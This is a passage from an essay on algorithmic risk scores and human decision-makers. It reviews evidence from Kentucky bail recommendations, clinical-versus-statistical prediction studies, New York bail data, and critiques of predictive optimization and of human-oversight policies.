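With J = 1, R = 3 and D = 2, the judge releases only defendants whose risk is below about 17 percent. If the judge considers everything, including the recommendation, and puts the risk of 100 defendants at 20 percent each, releasing them all costs society 20 × 3 = 60 and jailing them all costs 80 × 1 = 80, so the judge should release them. But the judge's own expected cost is 20 × 5 = 100 for releasing them and only 80 for jailing them, so the judge jails all 100 without having misjudged anyone's risk.

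The loss is greatest when the judge knows something that the algorithm doesn't. A judge who has heard a convincing account of a defendant's new job may follow the recommendation without mentioning it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some situations a recommendation makes decisions worse than no recommendation. That could not happen if people used advice only as information, because they could ignore whatever was useless. The distortion is also worst in uncertain cases, where the judge expects to be wrong fairly often with or without the recommendation and so has the most reason to prefer mistakes that follow it.

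Their proposed remedies change the design of the advice. If people are afraid to reject a recommendation to jail, the system should recommend jail less often. It could also give no recommendation in close cases, which loses some information but leaves the judge free to use their own. Good advice differs from a good automatic decision even when nobody is afraid to reject the advice. In the paper's simplest example, the judge and the algorithm have separate but equally informative evidence. With errors weighted as above, software deciding alone should jail anyone whose risk exceeds 25 percent, but software advising the judge should recommend jail only above 50 percent, because the judge will catch some of the remaining cases using their own evidence. An organisation that relabels the output of an automatic decision rule as advice has probably set the threshold in the wrong place.

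All of this assumes that decision-makers have something to lose by departing from a recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used bail cases from Kentucky to test whether recommendations change decisions in practice. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, described the case and often mentioned the defendant's risk level. The judge decided within a few minutes. The risk level was based on a score from 0 to 24, with 0 to 5 counted as low, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

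In June 2011 a new state law began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the points were calculated. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving a reason, in practice a few words such as "flight risk" to the officer on the phone. If recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk, this one should not have changed their decisions, because the risk levels were already available.

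Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the new law. Before it, 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released without money bail. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to high-risk defendants, whose treatment hardly changed.

A second comparison was between defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points, who are nearly alike in risk. Crossing from high to moderate risk raised the chance of the lenient decision by 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 after it. The difference, 6.2 percentage points, is the estimated effect of the recommendation. That is large at this end of the scale, where only 16 percent of defendants with 14 points got the lenient decision.

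The law also obliged judges to consider the risk levels, which some of them might previously have ignored, so part of the rise could have come from new information. To estimate how much, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The difference in lenient decisions across that line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After correcting for the remaining cases, Albright estimated an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points for defendants near the upper line, an increase of 30 to 40 percent in lenient decisions. The effect also appeared among people facing misdemeanour charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a label. Their chance of lenient bail rose by 15 points from about 66 percent.

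The study is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but weaker evidence about why. Albright suggests that judges complied because they could then blame the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. But they may also have complied because they thought they ought to respect a recommendation that came from a statute. A recommendation from a software company might have less force. The estimates near the upper line are also rather noisy because the period before the law was less than three months.

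The recommendation changed many of the Kentucky judges' decisions, but they also often departed from it. The share of cases in which they did not require money rose by 15 points, from 31 to 46 percent, so they still required it in roughly half of the cases in which the law recommended against it.

### Measuring the influence of a score

A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a score is a verdict. Suppose officers at two loan offices see the same kind of score, and each office receives 200 applications from people who score below the bank's recommended minimum. The officers at each office refuse 190. An inspector who saw only these figures would conclude that the offices use the score in the same way.

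Now suppose the inspector can find out what the officers would do with the same 200 files if they could not see the score.

| | First office | Second office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-scored applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Refusals with the score | 190 | 190 |
| Refusals without the score | 120 | 186 |
| Net change | 70 | 4 |

The score accounts for a net 70 refusals in the first office, or 35 percent of applicants. In the second it accounts for 4, or 2 percent, because officers who read the files reach nearly the same conclusions on their own. Officers in both offices agree with the score 95 percent of the time, but it determines the outcome for a large share of applicants only in the first.

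These are net figures, and the number of people whose result changed could be higher. In the second office, the score might have led officers to refuse 14 people they would have approved and to approve 10 they would have refused. The net change would still be 4, but 24 people would have received a different result. An inspector should therefore compare individual files where possible.

The SCHUFA finding shows agreement between scores and decisions, since banks refused nearly everyone with a poor score. It doesn't show how many of those people the banks would have refused after reading their bank statements. A court may still reasonably act on it, because the bank has the data for the better comparison and the applicant doesn't.

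A bank can make that comparison in several ways. It can hide the score from officers in a random sample of cases. It can ask officers to record a provisional decision before they see the score, though they may put little effort into it if they know the score is coming. Or it can compare decisions before and after introducing the score, as Albright did, if a similar group of cases remained unaffected. None of these needs to be very precise. If the bank randomly hid the score in 200 of 400 similar cases, chance alone could produce a difference of about five percentage points, which could explain the second office's 2 percent but not the first office's 35 percent.

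Even a good experiment can underestimate the score's influence. Officers who have used a score for ten years may have adopted its criteria, and hiding it for a month would not stop them from refusing the same people for the same reasons. Comparing their decisions with and without the score measures only the effect of seeing it now, which may be smaller than its effect over the ten years.

When no one can run an experiment, an inspector has to rely on the conditions in which people decide. These conditions and the comparison together provide a practical test for telling advice from a verdict.

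| Evidence | Closer to advice | Closer to a verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes with and without the score | Nearly the same, or different in a minority of cases | Different for many of the people affected |
| Override rate | Regular overrides for reasons specific to the case | Hardly any, or only token ones |
| Time per case | Enough to read the file and ask questions | Enough to read the score |
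| Other evidence | The officer sees facts the model did not use | The officer sees the score, or only the data behind it |
| Cost of departing | The same effort and exposure either way | Extra paperwork, permission or blame |

The first row should carry the most weight because it measures the score's influence directly. The other four rows help explain that influence. If officers in the first office have three minutes per case and need a manager's signature to approve a low-scored applicant, the 70 extra refusals are unsurprising, and the bank knows what to change. If they have an hour per case, have good evidence and don't need permission, they may simply have found the score persuasive, and an inspector should be slower to call the score a verdict.

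The burden of departing from the score is the easiest of these to underestimate. On paper, a Kentucky judge had only to say a few words to depart from the recommendation, but it still had a large effect. An inspector who reads only the written procedure will miss what officers fear may happen if they depart from the score and turn out to be wrong. It would help to ask what happened to the last person who did.

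By this test, judges in Kentucky had strong advice. They had only minutes per case and decided many cases differently once they had the recommendation, but they heard about the alleged offence as well as the risk level and departed from the recommendation about half the time. The score at the first loan office is much closer to a verdict. Officers there depart from it in only 5 percent of cases, and without it 80 of the 200 applicants would have got loans instead of 10.

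### How strong is "strongly"?

Companies can fairly complain that this approach gives them no fixed line. A bank can easily check whether a human signed a refusal, but it can't look up whether it draws strongly on a score that changes 35 percent of results, or one that changes 15 percent. A scoring agency is in a worse position, because the same score could be an automated decision at one bank and only information at another, depending on what each bank does with it, and the agency may not know.

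A numerical cut-off would be clearer but would probably work badly, because a company that knew the exact figure could stay just below it. If regulators announced that a score becomes a verdict when a bank refuses at least 90 percent of low-scored applicants, a bank could refuse 179 out of 200 and approve the other 21 more or less at random.

Courts already apply standards with no numerical threshold, such as negligence, and refine them case by case. They could also make this standard more predictable by deciding who has to prove what. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, a court could presume that it draws strongly on the score and let the bank show otherwise by hiding the score in a sample of cases. Only the second office would pass that test. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did something similar when it ruled against Uber for failing to show that its reviewers had more than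 a symbolic role. A scoring agency could require its clients, by contract, to run the same check and report the results.

That leaves uncertainty in the middle cases, where a score changes perhaps one result in ten, and the people affected bear much of it. OQ complained in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the Court's answer, which did not settle whether German law allowed the score. A cruder rule with a quick remedy might have been more useful to her.

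The comparison between the two offices also can't show whether the 70 additional refusals were mistakes. If most of those applicants would have defaulted, refusing them saved the bank money and spared them debts they could not repay. In that case, the officers who would have lent to them were making the mistakes, and the bank might do better still by taking away their discretion.

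## The view that the statistical rule should usually decide

Many psychologists who study human judgement would advise the bank to take that discretion away. They hold that a statistical rule should normally decide once tests on real outcomes show that it predicts at least as well as the staff. Staff would still collect the facts and could overrule the rule for something rare and unmistakable. On this view, a bank does nothing wrong if its officers follow an accurate score in 99 percent of cases.

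Supporters of these rules admit that many of them predict rather poorly, but deny that people with the same facts usually do better.

### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out the issue in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Someone with a file on a person can think it over and reach a conclusion, which Meehl called the clinical method, or put the facts into a formula or table and accept the result. Both methods can use the same facts, including subjective ones such as a nurse's note that a patient is withdrawn, but they combine them differently.

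Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared a formula with human judgement. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the people in all of them, once a critic had corrected the statistics in one. The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess examined the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Burgess listed 21 facts, such as age and earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

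A 1943 study by Sarbin compared college counsellors with a formula at predicting students' first-year grades. The formula used only a student's high-school record and aptitude-test score. The counsellors had both, along with personality and vocational tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

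Grove and four colleagues later gathered every such study they could find in English since the 1920s that concerned health or human behaviour and tested both methods on the same people. They found 136, on subjects from parole violations to business failures. In most of them the people had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. The researchers counted one method as better only if its advantage was at least as large as the difference between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that measure the formula did better in 64 studies, the people did better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 64. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Experience and professional training made little difference.

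The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than people on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies, and people did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. People did relatively worse when they had a clinical interview to draw on. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental-health practitioners, found a similar advantage for formulas, 13 percent, in its most stringent sample.

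Since almost half the studies were ties, it is safer to conclude that people seldom beat a formula than that a formula usually beats people. Grove and Meehl prefer the formula when there is a tie because it is cheaper. Meehl estimated that deciding by case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The lower cost is a good reason to prefer the formula if only accuracy and money matter, but a weaker one for somebody who thinks the patient or defendant has a right to be heard.

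### Why simple rules do well

Dawes argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them, which would explain how a counsellor with an interview and an eight-page form could do no better than two numbers. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula that combined the doctors' codings did.

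Dawes also compared different ways of choosing the weights in a formula. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A "model of the judge" is a formula that imitates a person's predictions. For the random formulas, the researchers decided only whether each fact should count for or against someone, and set the size of its weight at random.

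| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, tested on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

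The models of the judges are the most revealing. In the first study, a formula built from a clinician's own predictions did better than that clinician for 26 of the 29 clinicians. The formula can't have contained more information than the clinician had, since it was built only from the clinician's answers. It did better because it gave each fact the same weight every time, while the clinician gave a test result more weight in some cases than in others for no good reason.

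Random weights did about as well, so these formulas had not captured much special expertise either. It was enough to know which facts mattered and in which direction. Suppose X and Y are two uncorrelated facts about an applicant, each scaled to have a variance of 1. One college ranks people by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y. The two totals have a covariance of 2 + 2 = 4, and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. The colleges disagree about which fact matters more, but their rankings are similar.

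These studies were small, and the 0.19 in the last row comes from only 23 students. The correlations are also low. A dean told Dawes that a formula with a correlation of 0.4 was hardly better than a committee with 0.2, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16 percent of the variation is better than explaining 4 percent, and that nobody had shown that the rest could be predicted.

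People might learn better weights if they found out how their predictions turned out, but they seldom find out. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Some predictions make themselves come true. Dawes mentions a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, neglects it and gets a bad tip. Feedback does not reliably solve the problem either. In one experiment that Grove and Meehl describe, people diagnosing psychiatric patients learned the right answer immediately after each of 861 trials, and they still did not come close to the accuracy of a formula that weighted four facts equally.

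A well-known study by Dressel and Farid seems to contradict all this, but it gave participants feedback that real courts generally don't provide. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts that 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants, predicted who would commit another crime within two years, and learned after every answer whether they were right. They were right 62 percent of the time, against 65 percent for COMPAS. The paper repeated the experiment with nearly the same result. When the researchers withheld the feedback, the algorithms had a clearer advantage. The algorithms also did better than people when both had a longer list of facts to work with.

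### Bail in New York City

Most of the older studies involved a few hundred cases and no judges. Kleinberg and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) tested the idea on 758,027 defendants for whom New York City judges had made bail decisions between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main target variable was failure to appear. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for this, which has misled some readers.

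The researchers trained a model on defendants whom the judges had released, using age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race. They then applied it to cases not used in training. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released failed to appear. The researchers estimate that if the model had chosen whom to jail, failures to appear would have fallen by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Rearrests also fell in the simulations, including those for violent crimes, and the researchers found that the city could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities in detention.

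Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers used differences in strictness between judges. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar cases, more or less at random. The lenient one releases 90 and the strict one 80. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can have the model pick the 10 it rates riskiest to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The model did better than the stricter judges in this comparison.

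The comparison depends on the judges having similar cases, and on lenient judges being no better than others at spotting risks that the records omit. The headline figures also depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts, which is doubtful if judges jailed some of them for good reasons missing from the file. They also apply only if the model decides every case. Judges can reject a recommendation, as they often did in Kentucky, so a city that gave its judges the same model as advice should expect a different result, and quite possibly a smaller improvement.

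Later work supports the finding that judges make mistakes, but makes the size of the gain less certain. The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same number of New York decisions. He asked whether a judge's decisions could make sense under any plausible view of the costs of jail and release, instead of assuming that judges cared only about failures to appear. He also allowed for facts that the judge saw and the data lacked. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, at least 32 percent of judges made decisions that no such view could explain. For the remaining judges, the data can't distinguish a poor prediction from a different but defensible aim, so their departures from the model's ranking can't all be counted as errors.

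### Unequal treatment in plain sight

Consistency is also a matter of fairness. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decisionmakers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan describe courts where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and where one judge's decisions vary from day to day. Whether a medium-risk defendant goes home or to jail may depend on which judge is on duty. The judge gives a sensible reason either way, so the inequality is visible only to someone who compares thousands of files.

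A written rule is much easier to inspect than a judge's reasoning, which nobody can rerun on past cases. An auditor can run the rule on last year's cases, change the address in one file to see whether the score changes, and count the errors for each ethnic group.

The advantage of auditability disappears if the rule is secret, as Loomis and OQ both found. Anyone who relies on this argument should therefore also want outsiders to have access to the rule and the data. Many commercial scores would not meet that condition today.

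An audit can also show that a rule treats people consistently but badly. If police arrest people in one district for things they ignore in another, a model that predicts arrests will always give residents of the first district higher scores. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a study of hiring, offers somewhat more hope for models that learn from biased decisions. If recruiters dislike applicants from little-known colleges but occasionally hire one anyway, and those hires do well, a model can learn that the prejudice was mistaken. It couldn't learn this if the recruiters never made an exception. Cowgill concludes that such a model is more likely to reduce bias than to eliminate it.

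Defenders of rules think that humans generalise too, so they reject the common objection that a rule judges someone as a member of a group while a human looks at the individual. A caseworker who trusts a father because similar fathers have turned out well is generalising from the few past cases the caseworker remembers. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has defended generalisation in law along similar lines. Grove and Meehl call clinical experience "a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence" when the person telling the anecdotes has a professional licence.

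Dawes applies the same thinking to exceptions. When an admissions committee accepts someone with a low score because of a special talent, it gives that person a place that would otherwise have gone to an applicant with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. The committee will feel that it has been humane, and the rejected applicant never learns about the exception. The argument is strong when places are limited and the committee hears only some applicants' stories. It is weaker for bail decisions, because releasing one defendant does not usually require jailing another and the court can hear every defendant.

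### Better predictions and better decisions

Nearly all this evidence concerns how well people and formulas predict an outcome that researchers chose. Whether the formula would also make better decisions depends on whether that outcome is the one the decision-maker should care about.

Suppose a judge thinks a missed hearing does 10 units of harm. One defendant has a 35 percent chance of missing her hearing and supports three children, so the judge puts the harm of jailing her at 5 units. Another has a 25 percent chance of missing his and no dependants, so the judge puts the harm of jailing him at 2. Releasing the woman has an expected harm of 3.5, less than the harm of jailing her, so the judge releases her. Releasing the man has an expected harm of 2.5, more than the harm of jailing him, so the judge jails him. A study that counted only missed hearings would record this as an error, because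 the judge released the defendant more likely to miss a hearing.

Kleinberg and colleagues were aware of the problem and checked their results against other crimes and racial disparities. They also warn that a prediction is useful only if its users are clear about which consequences count. But court records rarely show who looks after a defendant's children, so the researchers could not check everything a conscientious judge might weigh.

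Defenders reply that officials can write their other aims into the rule. In the bail example, the court could record each defendant's dependants and jail a person only when 10 times the risk exceeds the harm of jailing them. The rule would then release the mother and jail the man, and do the same for everyone else in their positions. Defenders add that judges already make this trade-off, but each makes it differently and none has to state it.

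Dawes's favourite example of this approach comes from Denver, where in 1974 the police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one. The chief said it would stop an attacker more reliably, civil-liberties groups said it would cause terrible injuries, and each side hired ballistics experts to argue for its bullet. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the question of what a bullet should achieve from the question of how well each bullet achieved it. The policymakers answered the first with three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those criteria. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The city council adopted the winning bullet, which was better at stopping people than the old one and less likely to injure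 them.

Denver was lucky that such a bullet existed. Courts and welfare agencies usually have to trade one aim against another, and then the weights matter a great deal. Dawes tells another story that is closer to their situation. In 1970 the University of Oregon had to divide cuts in fellowships among its departments. Dawes proposed a points system based on merit and need, and was told that human judgement could not be systematised. Six months later the committee adopted such a system. Writing down the weights was no easier by then, but the committee had realised that it could not defend intuitive cuts to the people who lost by them.

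The reply is less convincing when nobody records the outcome that matters. A graduate school that cares about what its students achieve over 20 years can't wait for the data. Dawes still suggests using a formula that adds up test scores, grades and references, which probably all correlate positively with later achievement. That may well be fairer than relying on a committee's impressions, but the studies that favour formulas compared predictions with known outcomes, which the school can't do. Allegheny County has the same difficulty. It can give the prevention of harm to children whatever weight it likes, but it can't train or test a model on harm that nobody reported.

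## The view that prediction is the wrong basis for many decisions about individuals

Some researchers think that better records would solve only part of Allegheny County's problem. Even a model that predicted harm to children perfectly would not show whether a family needed an investigation or help with the rent. Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization, their term for this way of deciding, should be presumed illegitimate unless its developers can justify it. Several of their objections would still apply even if a model predicted better than any judge or caseworker, so studies in which formulas outperform experts don't refute them.

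People can also object on principle. Narayanan (2026) notes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that jailing defendants because of their predicted risk means locking them up to prevent future crimes, and that scholars have long disputed whether this is just. Wang and co-authors, including Narayanan, make a case that doesn't depend on this dispute. They argue that these systems fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

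### From 387 documents to eight systems

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the same faults recur in very different uses of prediction. They looked for examples of predictive optimization in 387 documents, including news stories about algorithms, papers from a machine-learning conference and descriptions of data-science contests with large prizes. To qualify, software had to make decisions about particular people, which ruled out software that chooses which streets the police should patrol. They found 47 candidates.

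The researchers then chose eight that were widespread, had serious effects, were still in use and had enough public documentation. Three are COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and Upstart's lending model. The others assess job applicants (HireVue), students who may drop out of college (Navigate), Facebook users at risk of suicide, patients who may need extra care (ImpactPro) and applicants for life insurance (Velogica). *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a summary by two of the researchers, reports that the team read more than 100 papers to choose the objections and settled on seven.

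| Objection | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A good prediction need not show which action would help. | A student who will probably drop out because of a move to another city gains little from tutoring. |
| The target variable differs from what the decision-maker cares about. | ImpactPro predicts healthcare costs, which are a poor guide to need among people who have trouble getting care. |
| The people a model scores differ from those whose records it learned from. | Some places that use the PSA have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in its training data. |
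| Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately. | The developer of a tool for detecting sepsis claimed a ranking accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, and a later study of its use in practice found 0.63. |
| If two groups have different rates of the outcome, a calibrated model will generally make unequal errors about them. | COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants. |
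| Proper appeals cost much of the money that automation saves. | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and many could not get incorrect data put right. |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score. | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their own. |

The researchers checked all seven objections against all eight systems and found some evidence in each of the 56 combinations. In 34 of them the evidence is only partial, meaning it comes from a similar system or from the researchers' own reasoning. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, which outsiders have studied heavily, account for 12 of the 22 better-supported combinations. For Velogica, all the evidence is partial. The researchers looked for faults rather than benefits, so their results can't show whether any of the eight systems does more harm than good.

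### A good prediction can recommend the wrong action

The objection that a prediction doesn't show which action would help is the most fundamental, because greater accuracy doesn't answer it. Suppose a college has 100 mentoring places, 200 students to consider, and a perfectly calibrated model of dropout risk. Half the students have a 60 percent risk, mostly because their families are about to move away. The other half have a 40 percent risk because they are struggling with the coursework.

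| Students | Dropouts without mentors | Dropouts with mentors | Dropouts prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 likely to move away | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| 100 struggling with coursework | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The college prevents 2 dropouts if it gives the mentoring places to the students with the highest risk, and 20 if it gives them to the students whom mentoring helps most. The model predicted risk correctly, but the college needed to know how much mentoring would help each student.

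In symbols, let x stand for a student's recorded features. The risk is

r(x) = P(dropout | no mentor, x),

and the benefit of a mentor is

b(x) = P(dropout | no mentor, x) − P(dropout | mentor, x).

The college can estimate r(x) from records of past students who had no mentor. To estimate b(x), it also needs comparable students who did have one, because nobody can observe the same student both with and without a mentor. It would probably have to assign some mentors at random and wait years for the results. That removes much of the appeal of prediction, which is that an organisation can build a model cheaply from records it already has.

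*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an American programme that scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 on how long they would probably stay on benefits. People with high scores had to attend employment and training services. The model predicted better than earlier ones in other states, but a 2003 study found that its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. An even more accurate model would not have helped the programme reach the people who would benefit from the services.

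Their own analysis of court data from Cook County, Illinois, is less clear-cut. The county had a grid that recommended supervision for defendants with high PSA scores. Supervision seemed to prevent slightly more missed hearings among riskier defendants, which is some support for the grid. But the estimated effect was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others, so ranking by risk would have put some people under supervision ahead of others whom supervision would have helped more. Liu and colleagues warn that the analysis is too limited to settle what the county should do.

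Decisions can also change the outcome that the model predicts. One hospital model predicted a low risk of readmission for patients with asthma. Wang and colleagues explain that these patients were more likely to go to intensive care, where they were treated well. If a hospital had treated them less because of the low score, it would have removed the care that made the score low. Bail decisions can instead raise the risk, since there is evidence that setting a higher amount makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.

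Finally, a prediction tends to narrow the choice of actions. A score for the risk of missing court can inform a decision about whether to jail a defendant, but it doesn't show why the defendant might miss court, such as forgetting the date or being unable to get time off work. Reminding defendants of their hearings reduces the number they miss. Kleinberg and colleagues examined whom New York City should jail to prevent missed hearings, but reminders might have prevented some of those absences without jailing anyone.

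### Who has to prove what

Wang and colleagues think campaigners have so far had to show that each new system does harm, and they want developers and the organisations that use the models to show instead that it won't. They offer 27 questions based on their seven objections, and would stop any developer who could not answer the questions satisfactorily.

People who hold this view think that anyone with power over others should have to justify using it. The public accepted predictive systems because their developers promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a system that doesn't deliver them has lost its justification. Since the objections arise from steps that developers take in building any such model, new models will probably have the same faults.

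Secrecy strengthens the argument. Outsiders know little about how Velogica works, so they can offer only circumstantial evidence against it. That helps its owner as long as critics have to prove their case, but if the owner had to prove that the system worked, disclosing nothing would hurt the owner's case.

The researchers would require more justification when the stakes are higher. A court that may jail someone would need more than a college that may refuse a place, and an employer would need less than either if applicants can easily go to its competitors. A travel agency that uses machine learning to choose who sees a holiday advertisement would need hardly any. The researchers also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would cause other serious harm.

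This last point shows a weakness in the proposal. Judges who jail people on intuition have never had to prove that they predict well, so a rule that requires proof only for models protects the practices that models would replace. If the New York estimates are even half right, that could keep people in jail needlessly while a developer worked through the 27 questions. Requiring the same evidence about existing practices would be fairer, but few courts or agencies have collected it, and a developer could hardly be expected to supply it alone.

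### Why a reviewer doesn't repair the system

An organisation could accept all these objections and promise that a person will check every score. Holders of this view think such a check changes less than it seems to, because the reviewer doesn't choose what the model predicts or which actions are available. Suppose a call screener in Allegheny County sees a high score for a family that has run out of money. According to Wang and colleagues, the model can't distinguish poverty from abuse. The screener may well be able to, and can dismiss the report. But the options at this stage are to investigate the family or leave it alone, and neither provides the money it needs.

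Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that promising human review can make things worse. Of the 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green doubts that people can provide the oversight these documents call for, but another part of the argument would hold even if they were fairly good at it.

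Agencies often defend a model by pointing out that staff can override it. Green replies that if officials don't trust a model without frequent overrides, or if it leaves out something the decision has to take into account, they should improve it or stop using it. Promising overrides lets the agency keep using the model without improving it.

In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence on the ground that the COMPAS score hadn't changed it. But a score has to change some sentences to be useful, as Green points out. It must then be good enough to justify those changes, and the judge's discretion doesn't make the score any better.

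Oversight also lets an agency take credit for a model without taking the blame. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker model as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it only a "second opinion". Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial-recognition software, which identifies people rather than predicting what they will do. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although by his own account the software was wrong 96 percent of the time.

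Green goes further and argues that even perfect reviewers would make an unjust system harder to oppose. This argument is persuasive only for systems that would be unjust even if their predictions were perfectly accurate. If a model's only fault is that it makes mistakes, reviewers who reliably caught them would be an improvement.

Green proposes replacing rules about reviewers with a requirement that an agency justify its model in writing before using it, with experiments on how people and the model perform together. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology. Green would still let a trustworthy algorithm make most of the decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people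 should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm if tests show that it improves their decisions.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop", which organisations use to reassure people about automated decisions. They compare this with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how little they harm the environment. The phrase makes sense in robotics, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. A person who monitors and adjusts the controller is literally part of a loop. There is no such loop when a bank refuses a loan, because information about the applicant comes from many sources and the decision does not normally go back to those sources.

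The metaphor would do little harm if people used it precisely, but a company can truthfully apply it both to an expert who investigates each case and to a clerk who clicks "approve". Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is of it. They accept the phrase for systems that learn from people's corrections, although that kind of loop exists to train the system, not to oversee it. Their paper is an argument about language and doesn't measure how often the phrase misleads people. Narayanan has noticed a related habit among vendors, who sell a tool as full automation and, when it makes mistakes, point to fine print requiring a human to make every decision.

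Wang and colleagues accept that their analysis applies less strongly when a person uses a score as one of several factors. This concession affects much of their best evidence, because COMPAS and the Allegheny tool both give scores to decision-makers who can depart from them. The faults in those scores are real, but the damage they do depends on how far the scores determine outcomes. In Allegheny, staff often overrode the high-risk default.

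Narayanan has since recommended that predictive tools be used only for decision support for now. Judges who override scores often have moral reasons that the designers ignored, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. Software also can't yet explain its decisions properly or adapt a policy to an unusual case. This recommendation is much closer to the usual argument for human decisions than to a rejection of prediction.

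### When prediction is the right tool

One good reply from those who favour statistical rules is that an organisation that gives up a model still has to decide somehow, and may decide worse. It could return to human judgement, whose inconsistency Meehl and Dawes documented. Or it could give priority to certain categories of people, such as veterans or households below a certain income. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose analysis Wang and colleagues discuss, argue that officials rarely say what such categories are meant to achieve or test whether they achieve it. Interest groups can get their own members added to the list. Income cut-offs also treat a family just below the line very differently from one just above it.

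Wang and colleagues answer that agencies could test their categories, and that formulas simple enough to work out by hand can be about as accurate as machine learning. This is a fair defence of simple formulas but a weak argument against prediction, since Dawes recommended such formulas because they predict well.

The other reply is that some decisions do depend on prediction. In a 2015 paper, Kleinberg and colleagues gave the example of carrying an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the weather, and everyone knows what it does if it rains, so you only need a forecast to decide. They thought hip and knee replacements were similar. Recovery takes months, so a patient who will soon die of something else gains little from the operation. They estimated that operating on other patients instead of the 10 percent at highest risk of dying soon would avoid 10,512 futile operations.

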